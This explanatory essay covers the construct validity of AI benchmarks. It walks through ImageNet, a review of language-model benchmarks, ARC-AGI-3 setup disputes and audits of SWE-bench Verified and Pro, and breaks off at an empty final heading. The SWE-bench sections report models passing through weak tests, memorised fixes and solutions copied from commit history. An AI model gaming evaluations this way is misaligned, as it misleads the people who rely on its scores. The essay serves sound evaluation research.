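A benchmark score describes only cases like those in the test, even when the test set is clean and the model has a clear lead over its rivals and no known shortcuts. Readers usually want to know about a broader ability, often the one the benchmark is named after. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, but its score counts only how many final answers exactly match the answer key. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and the same difficulty arises when someone claims that a language model can reason.

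### Five inferences and their conditions

Freiesleben and Zezulka take from educational testing the view that validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a score, so that one score can justify a modest conclusion and fail to justify an ambitious one. They write this as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where *M(F)* stands for the scores of a set of models *F*, *A* for additional assumptions and *I* for the inference. Without the assumptions, the scores describe only how the models did on those test cases. Ambitious conclusions usually combine several smaller inferences, and Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for five of them.

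| Inference | What it concludes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model will score about the same on more cases of this kind. | The independence, sampling and size conditions on the test set |
| Extrapolation | It will score about the same on other benchmarks for the same task. | Scores hold up on related problems and data, and one measure of error is informative about others. |
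| Conceptualisation | The score describes the task itself. | The problem captures the essentials of the task, the data cover its categories, and the metric reflects doing it well. |
| Predictability | No model could do much better. | The models are varied and the dataset large, and the data include the facts that matter. |
| Decision | Someone should act on the score in a certain way. | The rule for acting reflects costs and benefits, treats subgroups fairly and has no harmful effects on the wider system. |

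Extrapolation and conceptualisation are easy to confuse. Researchers can check extrapolation by running the models on other benchmarks, but conceptualisation depends mostly on an argument about what the task involves. The last condition for decisions comes from experience with school exams, which can change what teachers teach.

The predictability inference is unusual because it starts from bad scores. In 2017 the Fragile Families Challenge asked researchers to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds from years of survey data on their families. Teams submitted 160 models. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a lay-off. These low scores may reflect limits in the data rather than show that nobody can predict how lives turn out. The survey covered only 4,242 families,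 which is very few for the 12,942 features it recorded. Researchers who later interviewed 40 of the children and their families also found causes that the survey had missed, such as a network of people outside the immediate family that explained one girl's unexpectedly good grades. In another study, of people in their 40s, predictions of hourly wages scored 0.53. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept only the narrower claim that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor, especially for young and marginalised people.

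They got there by a procedure with four steps, which comes from educational testing:

1. State the intended conclusion, including the ability and how widely the claim applies.
2. List the conditions under which the scores would support it.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports, then go through the steps again.

The education researcher Michael Kane compared such a chain of inferences to a bridge that no one can cross if one span fails. A long chain can also be doubtful when no inference has clearly failed. Someone who is 80% confident in each of four independent inferences should be only about 41% confident in all four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), so it makes sense to examine the weakest one first.

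### What ImageNet scores showed about image classification

The error rate on ImageNet's yearly challenge fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points, and much of the field switched to neural networks. Computer vision researchers treated these scores as a measure of progress in image classification generally. Using the scores this way requires three of the five inferences.

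Researchers had used the same test images for years and could have adapted their models to them, so it looked doubtful that the models would generalise. In 2019 Recht and colleagues collected new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models scored about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images but kept their ranking. Adaptation to the old images should have made this drop larger for newer models, or at least no smaller, but the newer and more accurate models dropped less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the drop came mainly from subtle differences in how the two sets of images had been collected.

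That conclusion supports generalisation but weakens the case for extrapolation. If a model loses more than 10 points on a careful attempt to repeat the same collection procedure, nobody should expect its ImageNet score to carry over to photographs from somewhere else. Later datasets have also produced large drops, and even slightly corrupting the images can cause one. Rankings have carried over much better. Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet models on other image-classification tasks in 2019 and found almost the same order. Salaudeen and Hardt took six learning algorithms that had raised ImageNet scores, trained them on an alternative dataset called ImageNot, and found similar gains.

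Conceptualisation is plausible within limits. The 1,000 categories cover a wide range of things, though the organisers added 90 dog breeds to make the task harder. A more serious problem is that each image has one official label, while about 20% of the images could reasonably have several. To compensate, the challenge accepted an answer if the official label was among the model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that, for a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", this rule counts the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" as fully correct. It counts "standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign, Irish terrier" as an error, although those guesses would sensibly describe a dog in a street. When experts supplied all the suitable labels for each image, the improvements from one model to the next looked smaller.

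So a model that does better on ImageNet will usually do better on other collections of images too, but we can't expect a model with 3.57% error on ImageNet to misclassify about 3.57% of images elsewhere. Knowing which models do better was enough for researchers deciding which methods to develop further, but it isn't enough for someone who needs to know how many mistakes a model will make on their own pictures. A hospital would also want separate evidence before assuming that models rank in the same order on X-rays.

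### What 445 language-model benchmarks set out to measure

Most people would describe ImageNet's task in the same way, but benchmarks for language models are often meant to measure abilities whose meaning is disputed. To find out how benchmark makers deal with this, Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. The experts then answered 21 questions about each paper, covering the ability its benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

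The papers defined the ability in 78.2% of cases. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one. About 59% of the 445 benchmarks therefore had either a contested definition or none. (In its recommendations, the review applies the 47.8% to all benchmarks, which would make the problem slightly larger.) A benchmark with a contested definition can still be useful if its makers say which meaning they chose, because readers can then judge whether it is the meaning they care about.

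The choice of tasks creates another gap between a benchmark's score and the ability it is named after. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only tasks that researchers had constructed, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. About 39% took at least some of their questions from convenient sources. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition. It forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a high score is weak evidence that a model can solve problems with awkward numbers. Scoring can also understate a model's ability. In 21.1% of the benchmarks, answers had to be in a particular format, and a model that solves the problem but gets the format wrong receives the same zero as one that cannot solve it.

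Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured the claimed ability. About a third compared models with people, and slightly fewer compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. These percentages are approximate, because two experts who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review leaves out benchmarks that appeared only on company websites or after 2024. A benchmark may still be a good test even if its paper gives no evidence of validity.

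### Two tests of validity, two answers

Statistical tests of construct validity exist, but they can disagree. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied two of them to economic benchmarks, which are supposed to stand in for paid professional work and the use of software tools over many steps. GDPval is the best known. Companies look at these scores when they choose a model, and a separate column on a leaderboard is worth having only if it adds something to the others. Zhu used a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. It had 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 of the benchmarks he studied, four of them economic. (A configuration is a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort.)

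The structural test uses factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. If economic benchmarks measure a distinct ability, they should form a factor of their own. Instead, a single factor dominated all 12 benchmarks. It closely followed the models' release dates, so Zhu removed the effect of date and repeated the analysis. The second factor had a strength of 0.91, below the 1.57 needed to exceed what random data of the same size would normally produce.

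The predictive test holds out one economic benchmark at a time and predicts models' scores on it from the other 11. The average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the held-out scores. Predictions based on three factors explained 81%, and the statistical interval for the improvement excluded zero. By this test, the benchmarks contain information that a single score for general ability does not capture.

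These results conflict less than they seem to, because the structural test can detect a second factor only if the pattern is strong, and 96 configurations are not many, while the predictive test can detect a small improvement. The three factors also improved predictions of the eight benchmarks that were not economic, so the extra information is not specifically about economic work. The improvement appeared only with linear prediction methods, which fitted the data best. With decision-tree methods, the single average did better.

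Both tests compare benchmarks with one another. A whole leaderboard could be perfectly consistent and still be little help to a buyer who wants to know whether a model can do, for example, an accountant's job. Zhu acknowledges this and recommends that anyone who claims a benchmark is valid should say which test it passed.

### The dispute over benchmarks

Complaints about the names are much older than language models. In the 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to colleagues who gave their programs names like UNDERSTAND before showing that the programs understood anything. He suggested calling such a program G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood.

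David Chapman, who worked in AI in the 1980s, made a similar charge in *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* (Meaningness, 2018). He argues that researchers replace a messy real task with a tidy formal problem and use the same word for both, so they can make fast progress on the formal problem and believe it is progress on the real task. He asks readers to imagine a 1950s advertisement for an automatic dishwasher that shows dirty plates before and clean ones after. Someone who had never seen the machine might picture a two-armed robot standing at the sink, and expect it to make the beds as well. The advertisement would be accurate about the plates, but the viewer would form a false expectation because they didn't know how the machine works.

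According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that a benchmark can faithfully represent only a well-specified task. That would rule out most claims to measure general abilities. Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that the problem gets worse as researchers build systems to do well on a benchmark, because "learning" or "reasoning" gradually comes to mean whatever the benchmark can detect. He proposes a strict standard under which a benchmark fails if a system without the right internal mechanism can pass it.

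Someone who only wants clean plates has no reason to care that a dishwasher has no arms. How it works matters when we want to predict what else it can do. Whether knowing the mechanism improves those predictions is an empirical question, and Kalaitzidis accepts that his approach should be rejected if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions just as well.

Other critics are more concerned with who runs the tests. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and didn't disclose this until after it had announced its o3 model, which it promoted partly by citing the model's FrontierMath score. The paper also quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that Meta had "fudged" its Llama 4 results slightly by using different models for different benchmarks. It concludes that many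 benchmarks are largely useless because they lack validity evidence. The two cases are good reasons to distrust the scores a company reports for its own models. Independent testers with private questions can solve most of that problem, but even an honestly reported score may not show the ability the benchmark is named after.

Moritz Hardt, whose book on benchmarks supplied the "one simple trick" of held-out testing, agrees that benchmarks are broken but thinks they can be fixed. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". The case for benchmarks rests on the ImageNet evidence that rankings carry over, and on what the field achieved by competing on them. Benchmarks have also exposed exaggerated claims. In 1987 DARPA's first speech benchmark showed that the most advanced AI systems could not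 beat supposedly dumb statistical methods, and interest and funding fell away. In biology, a prediction contest that began in 1994 showed that AlphaFold far outperformed earlier methods of working out protein structures. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Much of this defence is compatible with the criticism. Hardt's evidence supports using benchmarks to compare methods, which requires only that rankings extrapolate. McDermott and Chapman object to conceptualisation, the inference from a score to the ability the benchmark is named after. A researcher choosing the better of two training methods can follow Hardt and ignore the name, but a minister who reads that a model has "expert-level reasoning" is relying on the inference that McDermott and Chapman criticise.

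### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the test setup

The ARC-AGI benchmark is named after artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs it, uses that term for a system that could learn anything a person can, just as efficiently. The third version, announced on 25 March 2026, consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. People can solve all of the games. Leading AI models scored under 1% that month, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*.

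The models' scores depend heavily on the test setup, and ARC Prize now reports scores for two setups. The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, called a provider adapter, uses memory features that the model's developer designed. These features keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it becomes too long.

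| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The dispute began with the first row. In July OpenAI complained that the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, and described in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* what happened when the reasoning was kept. ARC Prize replied that it left out companies' own settings to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September it was publishing both kinds of score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%. The Next Web credited the harness, the software around the model, in its headline *OpenAI's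 AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

That headline is an overstatement. Between July and September, the score on the standard setup rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, and the adapter can't have caused that rise. The further rise to 99.9% shows what the memory features add to the same model. Comparing 7.8% with 99.9% would mix the two effects. It is also unclear whether the standard setup is the fairer comparison with people, who don't lose their train of thought after every move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defends the setup because it provides all the information needed to solve each game, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage under those conditions.

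OpenAI's models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they act. In the September results, GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard setup ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level, even with reasoning switched off. If the games had been too hard for the model to understand, better memory should not have made the amount of reasoning almost irrelevant. On the standard setup, the model was probably held back by difficulty keeping track of what it had already learned.

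GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) confirms that this was with the adapter. The 70.3% score comes from ARC Prize, as quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). The 100% score supports the claim that this model, with OpenAI's memory features, can learn and win unfamiliar games of this kind, so it is the relevant score for someone who would use those features anyway. The 70.3% score shows how well the model does when it must decide for itself what to write down, and it can be compared with other models' scores under the same conditions.

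Even the ranking depends on the setup. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's results list Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, behind GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%. The list does not label the setups, but a score so far above 79% presumably came from an adapted one. ARC Prize also reports single runs instead of averages, so a gap of two or three points may be luck. ImageNet's rankings were stable across datasets, but that may not hold for two close competitors whose scores depend on how much the setup lets them remember.

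A purpose-built setup can also help a weaker model a great deal. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used a compressed open-source model that ran on a single graphics card without internet access. The agents tested guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition. This score is not directly comparable with those in the table because the competition has its own rules and limits. It also reflects the performance of the whole system, which included some additional training.

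None of these scores shows that a model can handle open-ended work. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity of the real world.

### What a failed test or a flawed test can show

Scores of under 1% in March looked like strong evidence that AI models could not learn unfamiliar games. The later results make it hard to say how much of that failure was due to the models and how much to the setup, since nobody had yet published scores for both. Psychologists have long dealt with the same problem, which they call the distinction between competence and performance. Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 conference talk. Jean Piaget saw that babies younger than about nine months don't search for a hidden object, and concluded that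 they don't know it still exists. Many later researchers think that the babies do know, but forget to search or can't yet coordinate the movements.

Mitchell, a computer scientist on ARC Prize's academic panel, and her group tested o3 and two other models on a simpler relative of the first ARC benchmark, asking them to state the rule behind each puzzle as well as solve it. When the puzzles came as text, about 30% of the models' correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or was not the one the puzzle's author intended, compared with about 10% for people, so accuracy alone overstated the models' abstract reasoning. Accuracy sometimes understated it when the puzzles came as images, because the models stated the right rule but failed to draw the answer after misjudging something like the size of the grid.

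A short calculation shows how much a result should change our minds. Let *a* be the chance that a model with the ability passes the test, and *b* the chance that a model without it passes. If we start out thinking that the ability is as likely as not, then after a pass

$$P(\text{ability} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

and after a failure the probability is (1 − *a*) / ((1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*)). The values below are invented.

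| Test | *a* | *b* | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| Has a shortcut | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| Setup gets in the way | 0.2 | 0.05 | 80% | 46% |
| Anyone can pass | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a model passes a test that we think is sound, and our estimate that it has the ability rises from 50% to 90%. Then someone discovers that the answers were on the internet, so any model could have passed. The estimate should go back to 50%, and no lower. A flaw in the test removes a reason to believe that the model has the ability, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks it. Critics who show that a benchmark is contaminated, or that it measures something narrower than its name, often write as if they had shown that the model lacks the ability. To show that, they need a test that a model with the ability would probably pass and that this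 model fails, as in the first two rows.

The third row resembles ARC-AGI-3 in March. If a model succeeds despite an unhelpful setup, we have strong evidence that it has the ability, but we learn almost nothing if it fails.

### Moving the goalposts

People who are impressed by AI often accuse critics of moving the goalposts, meaning that when a machine does something a critic said machines couldn't do, the critic picks something else. ARC-AGI looks like an example. Its creator, François Chollet, presented the original puzzles as a way to measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence". OpenAI's o3 then scored 87.5% on one set of them, and two harder versions have followed.

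ARC Prize says the series is meant to measure the gap between current AI and AGI. A new version therefore concentrates on tasks that current models do badly, and a very low score at launch is partly due to how the designers chose the tasks. This makes the series useful for finding weaknesses, but launch scores can't show that AI has made no progress, because the next version would start low however much progress there had been.

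ARC Prize has a good defence against the narrower charge that it changed its mind after the fact. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this in September. It had expected AI models to need many more moves than people, even in games the models could solve. It tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of moves for each level among those who completed it. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize reported that its expectation had been wrong.

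In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of the claims made for neural networks, called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and suspected that there would be "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. He may well be right, but his forecast is harder to assess because he named no particular task or score, so almost any later result would be compatible with it.

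It can be fair to reject a test after a model has passed it, because some faults show up only then. But the same reasoning has to apply to failures, so someone who dismisses the 100% because the setup helped the model should also stop citing scores from a setup that hindered it. Likewise, a company that blames its model's low score on the test setup should say which setup produced any high score it quotes.

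A commitment is fair only if its author makes it before the results are in. The author names the ability in ordinary words and specifies the test, the setup, the number of attempts and the score that would count as success. The author also states what they will conclude from a success and from a failure, and which discoveries, such as leaked questions, would cancel the result either way. For example, a sceptic of the claim that a model can learn unfamiliar games might have written in March: "If a model scores above 90% on games it has not seen, using only general memory features, I will accept that it can learn games of this kind. I will not conclude that it can run a business." By September, anyone who had signed that would have had to accept that a model can learn games of this kind.

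Zhu's study of economic benchmarks shows what keeping such a commitment involves. In a plan fixed before capturing the data, Zhu predicted that removing the effect of release dates would cut the share of the dominant factor by at least 15 percentage points. The cut was 14.9 points, and Zhu reported the prediction as failed. Counting each model once, instead of once for every setting, would have given a cut of 24.1 points and met the threshold, but Zhu kept the original unit for the main result and published the other figure beside it. The plan's one gap was the lack of a specified prediction method for the predictive test, and the answer turned out to depend on that choice.

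## A worked case: tests of AI coding agents, 2024 to 2026

A coding agent is a language model that can search, edit and run a software project by itself. Companies choose between agents partly by their scores on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real bug reports. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around it. The director needs to know how many of the company's own bugs the agent would fix well enough to keep. Between 2024 and 2026 several groups compared the benchmarks' results with experienced programmers' judgements. They found so many errors that OpenAI, which had created one version and recommended another, abandoned both.

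### How SWE-bench grades a change

On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, people report a bug or request a feature by opening an "issue". Someone then writes a change to the code, called a patch, and submits it to the project's maintainers, who either merge it into the code or ask for changes. SWE-bench consists of issues that people had already resolved in this way in 12 Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and must write its own patch.

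The grader is a program that runs two groups of the project's own tests, which are short programs that call a piece of code and check the result. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second already passes on the old code and is run again to catch patches that break something else. The agent doesn't see these tests, and its patch counts as correct only if they all pass.

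The original benchmark came out in 2023 with 2,294 tasks. GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of them in early trials, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026), and a system called SWE-agent raised this to about 12.5% by giving the model better tools for handling files. Some of the failures came from flaws in the benchmark, where issues were vague or tests rejected good patches. OpenAI therefore had 93 developers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. The top score on Verified passed 50% by late 2024 and 70% by late 2025.

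### A wrong patch that passed every test

One task was to make a function in seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, handle missing values. The function, PolyFit, fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values. The project's test covered only data with missing values in both *x* and *y*. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that deletes missing values from *x* and *y* separately, then stops with an error if the two lists have different lengths.

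The patch passed the test, but the function can fail when a point is missing only one of its values. Suppose there are five points. If the third is missing both values, four *x* values and four *y* values remain, and the function works. If the third is missing only its *x* value, four *x* values and five *y* values remain, and the user gets an error message instead of a curve. If one point is missing its *x* value and another its *y* value, four of each remain, but the function will probably pair values from different points without warning.

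In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found this patch by having a language model write extra tests. They ran the new tests on each agent's patch and on the original human fix, and two of the researchers examined every case where the results differed. In Verified, 26 of the 500 tasks had tests that were too weak. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed those tests, 92 were wrong. The grader also misread some test results in the text log, for example when a result ran over two lines. Correcting this exposed 79 wrong patches, a few of which the new tests had also caught.

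The corrections changed 11 of the 45 places on Verified's leaderboard but hardly changed the scores. Seven of the leading agent's patches no longer counted as passes, and its score fell from 55.0% to 53.6%. The second-place agent had three fewer passes and fell from 54.2% to 53.6%, so the two tied. These figures are lower limits, because the method can examine a task only if some agent has already passed it.

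SWE-bench's problems are common among tests of agents. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two requirements for such tests. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an answer if and only if the task is done. Task validity means that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, seven failed the first requirement and seven failed the second. On a benchmark of airline customer service, an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some customers in that benchmark ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counted doing nothing as a correct refusal.

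### What maintainers thought of patches that passed

A patch can also fix the bug and still be one no maintainer would merge. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often this happens. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These three projects supply 95 of Verified's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches as they would real ones, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. The patches came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The tests had passed 265 of the patches and failed 31.

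Maintainers disagree with one another, and their standards change, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is bad. To measure this noise, METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided the acceptance rate for each model by this figure:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{raw acceptance rate}}{0.68}$$

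If maintainers accepted patches for 34% of a model's tasks, the adjusted rate is 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because the human fixes pass all the tests.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, and without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the five models passed the tests on roughly 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted patches for about 23%, or 34% after adjustment.

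The adjustment is imprecise because it is based on only 47 fixes. The 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's own error estimates leave out. If the true figure were 55%, the average gap would be about 16 points. At 81%, it would be about 30. So the size of the gap is uncertain, but noise in the reviews is unlikely to explain all of it.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The mix varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had few more patches accepted than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were now for quality alone rather than for failing the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. METR (2025), an earlier and smaller study, had already listed quality faults that the project's tests don't measure, including missing documentation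 and code that was brittle or hard to read.

METR does not conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after the first review, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. The reviews were also somewhat artificial. Maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, but they ignored missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The imaginary director can therefore use the study to judge what to expect from an agent of that period that works alone and submits once, but a programmer who sends poor patches back can't use it to judge how good the final version would be.

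Maintainers' acceptance rate also seemed to be rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence for this was weaker. When METR kept only the models that were the best available on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which could easily be chance.

### OpenAI's audit of Verified

Between the summer of 2025 and February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. Its creators wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the tasks.

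That figure is the flawed share of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, not of the whole benchmark. It works out at about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details the issue never mentioned. One task is to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, take account of type hints. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function from the human programmer's solution, so a patch that solves the problem still fails if it has no function with that name. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked behaviour the issue didn't describe. For example, one task comes from a fix to the mathematics library SymPy that resolved three issues. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

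Models were passing some of the 82 flawed tasks. If all 82 had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 84%, and 80.9% would have been close to the limit. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description never clearly specifies. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, which the model could have learned from the release notes.

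To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, using different prompts to draw out anything they had memorized. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's identification number alone, down to the line numbers of the change. This is strong evidence that the models were trained on some of the answers. OpenAI's conclusion that further gains on Verified "increasingly reflect" exposure to the benchmark is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points that exposure added to the models' scores.

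OpenAI's audit counted tasks whose tests could reject a good patch, while METR counted good patches that the tests did reject. This difference helps explain why the results seem to conflict. The 31 failed patches that METR checked covered 27 issues, and maintainers found a valid patch for only one issue. Even when a task's tests are too narrow, the agent's patch may be wrong or badly written, and then a maintainer rejects it too. METR's sample was also small and came from only three projects, so the true share of issues with a wrongly rejected patch could be as high as about 19%.

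### The replacement and the second audit

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, in which the Center for AI Safety adopts the benchmark for a public dashboard, reports that its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Within eight months, the best score on that set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%.

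In July 2026, five months after its recommendation, OpenAI audited Pro as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the method. An automated filter checked each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the code and investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task.

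| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of all tasks with weak tests as the commonest label | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The two reviews mostly agreed about what was wrong, with overlapping judgements in 74% of the cases that the agents had categorised. They differed most over weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass and so make models look better than they are. The agents' review was less likely to identify this fault.

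If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model could score at most 70% by passing only the sound ones. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must also have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memorised solutions.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had already dropped Pro because some models copied the solution from the project's commit history, the record of changes stored with its code. A careful test setup can prevent this. When the research group Epoch AI runs Verified, it deletes all history after the date of the issue and cuts off the agent's internet access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

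Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks without its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders cannot recalculate the old scores using only the sound tasks. He proposes that every published leaderboard should include an "audit trail" with the results of any review, the hidden requirements in the tests, the precautions against leakage and a second score on the cleaner tasks.

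### Errors in both directions

Strict tests fail good patches and so understate an agent's ability, while weak tests and memorised fixes overstate it. How auditors choose their sample affects which errors they find. OpenAI began its first audit with tasks that a model often failed, which is a good way to find strict tests but would rarely find weak ones, because tasks with weak tests are easy to pass. Yu and colleagues began with patches that had passed, so they could find only errors that overstate the agent's ability. Anyone who read just one of these studies could conclude that the scores were all too low or all too high.

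Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Let *t* be the share of tasks that an agent truly solves, *a* the chance that the grader fails a correct patch and *b* the chance that it passes a wrong one. The reported score is then

$$s = t(1-a) + (1-t)\,b$$

Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct solutions (*a* = 0.1) and accepts 20% of wrong ones (*b* = 0.2). An agent that solves 70% of tasks scores 63% + 6% = 69%, which is almost right even though the grader misjudges 13% of the tasks. An agent that solves 90% scores 83%. The leaderboard shows a 14-point difference instead of the true 20, because the grader's errors multiply every difference by 1 − *a* − *b*, here 0.7. So a benchmark can score an agent almost correctly and still understate how much better another agent is.

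The formula assumes that the grader treats all agents alike, which is false when some agents have memorised the fix. Most agents that were not trained on the fix will fail a test that requires the name `get_annotation`, but an agent that has memorised it will use the right name. Strict tests therefore widen a contaminated model's advantage, so subtracting the same number of points from each of Pro's scores would not correct them.

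### Results for models from late 2026

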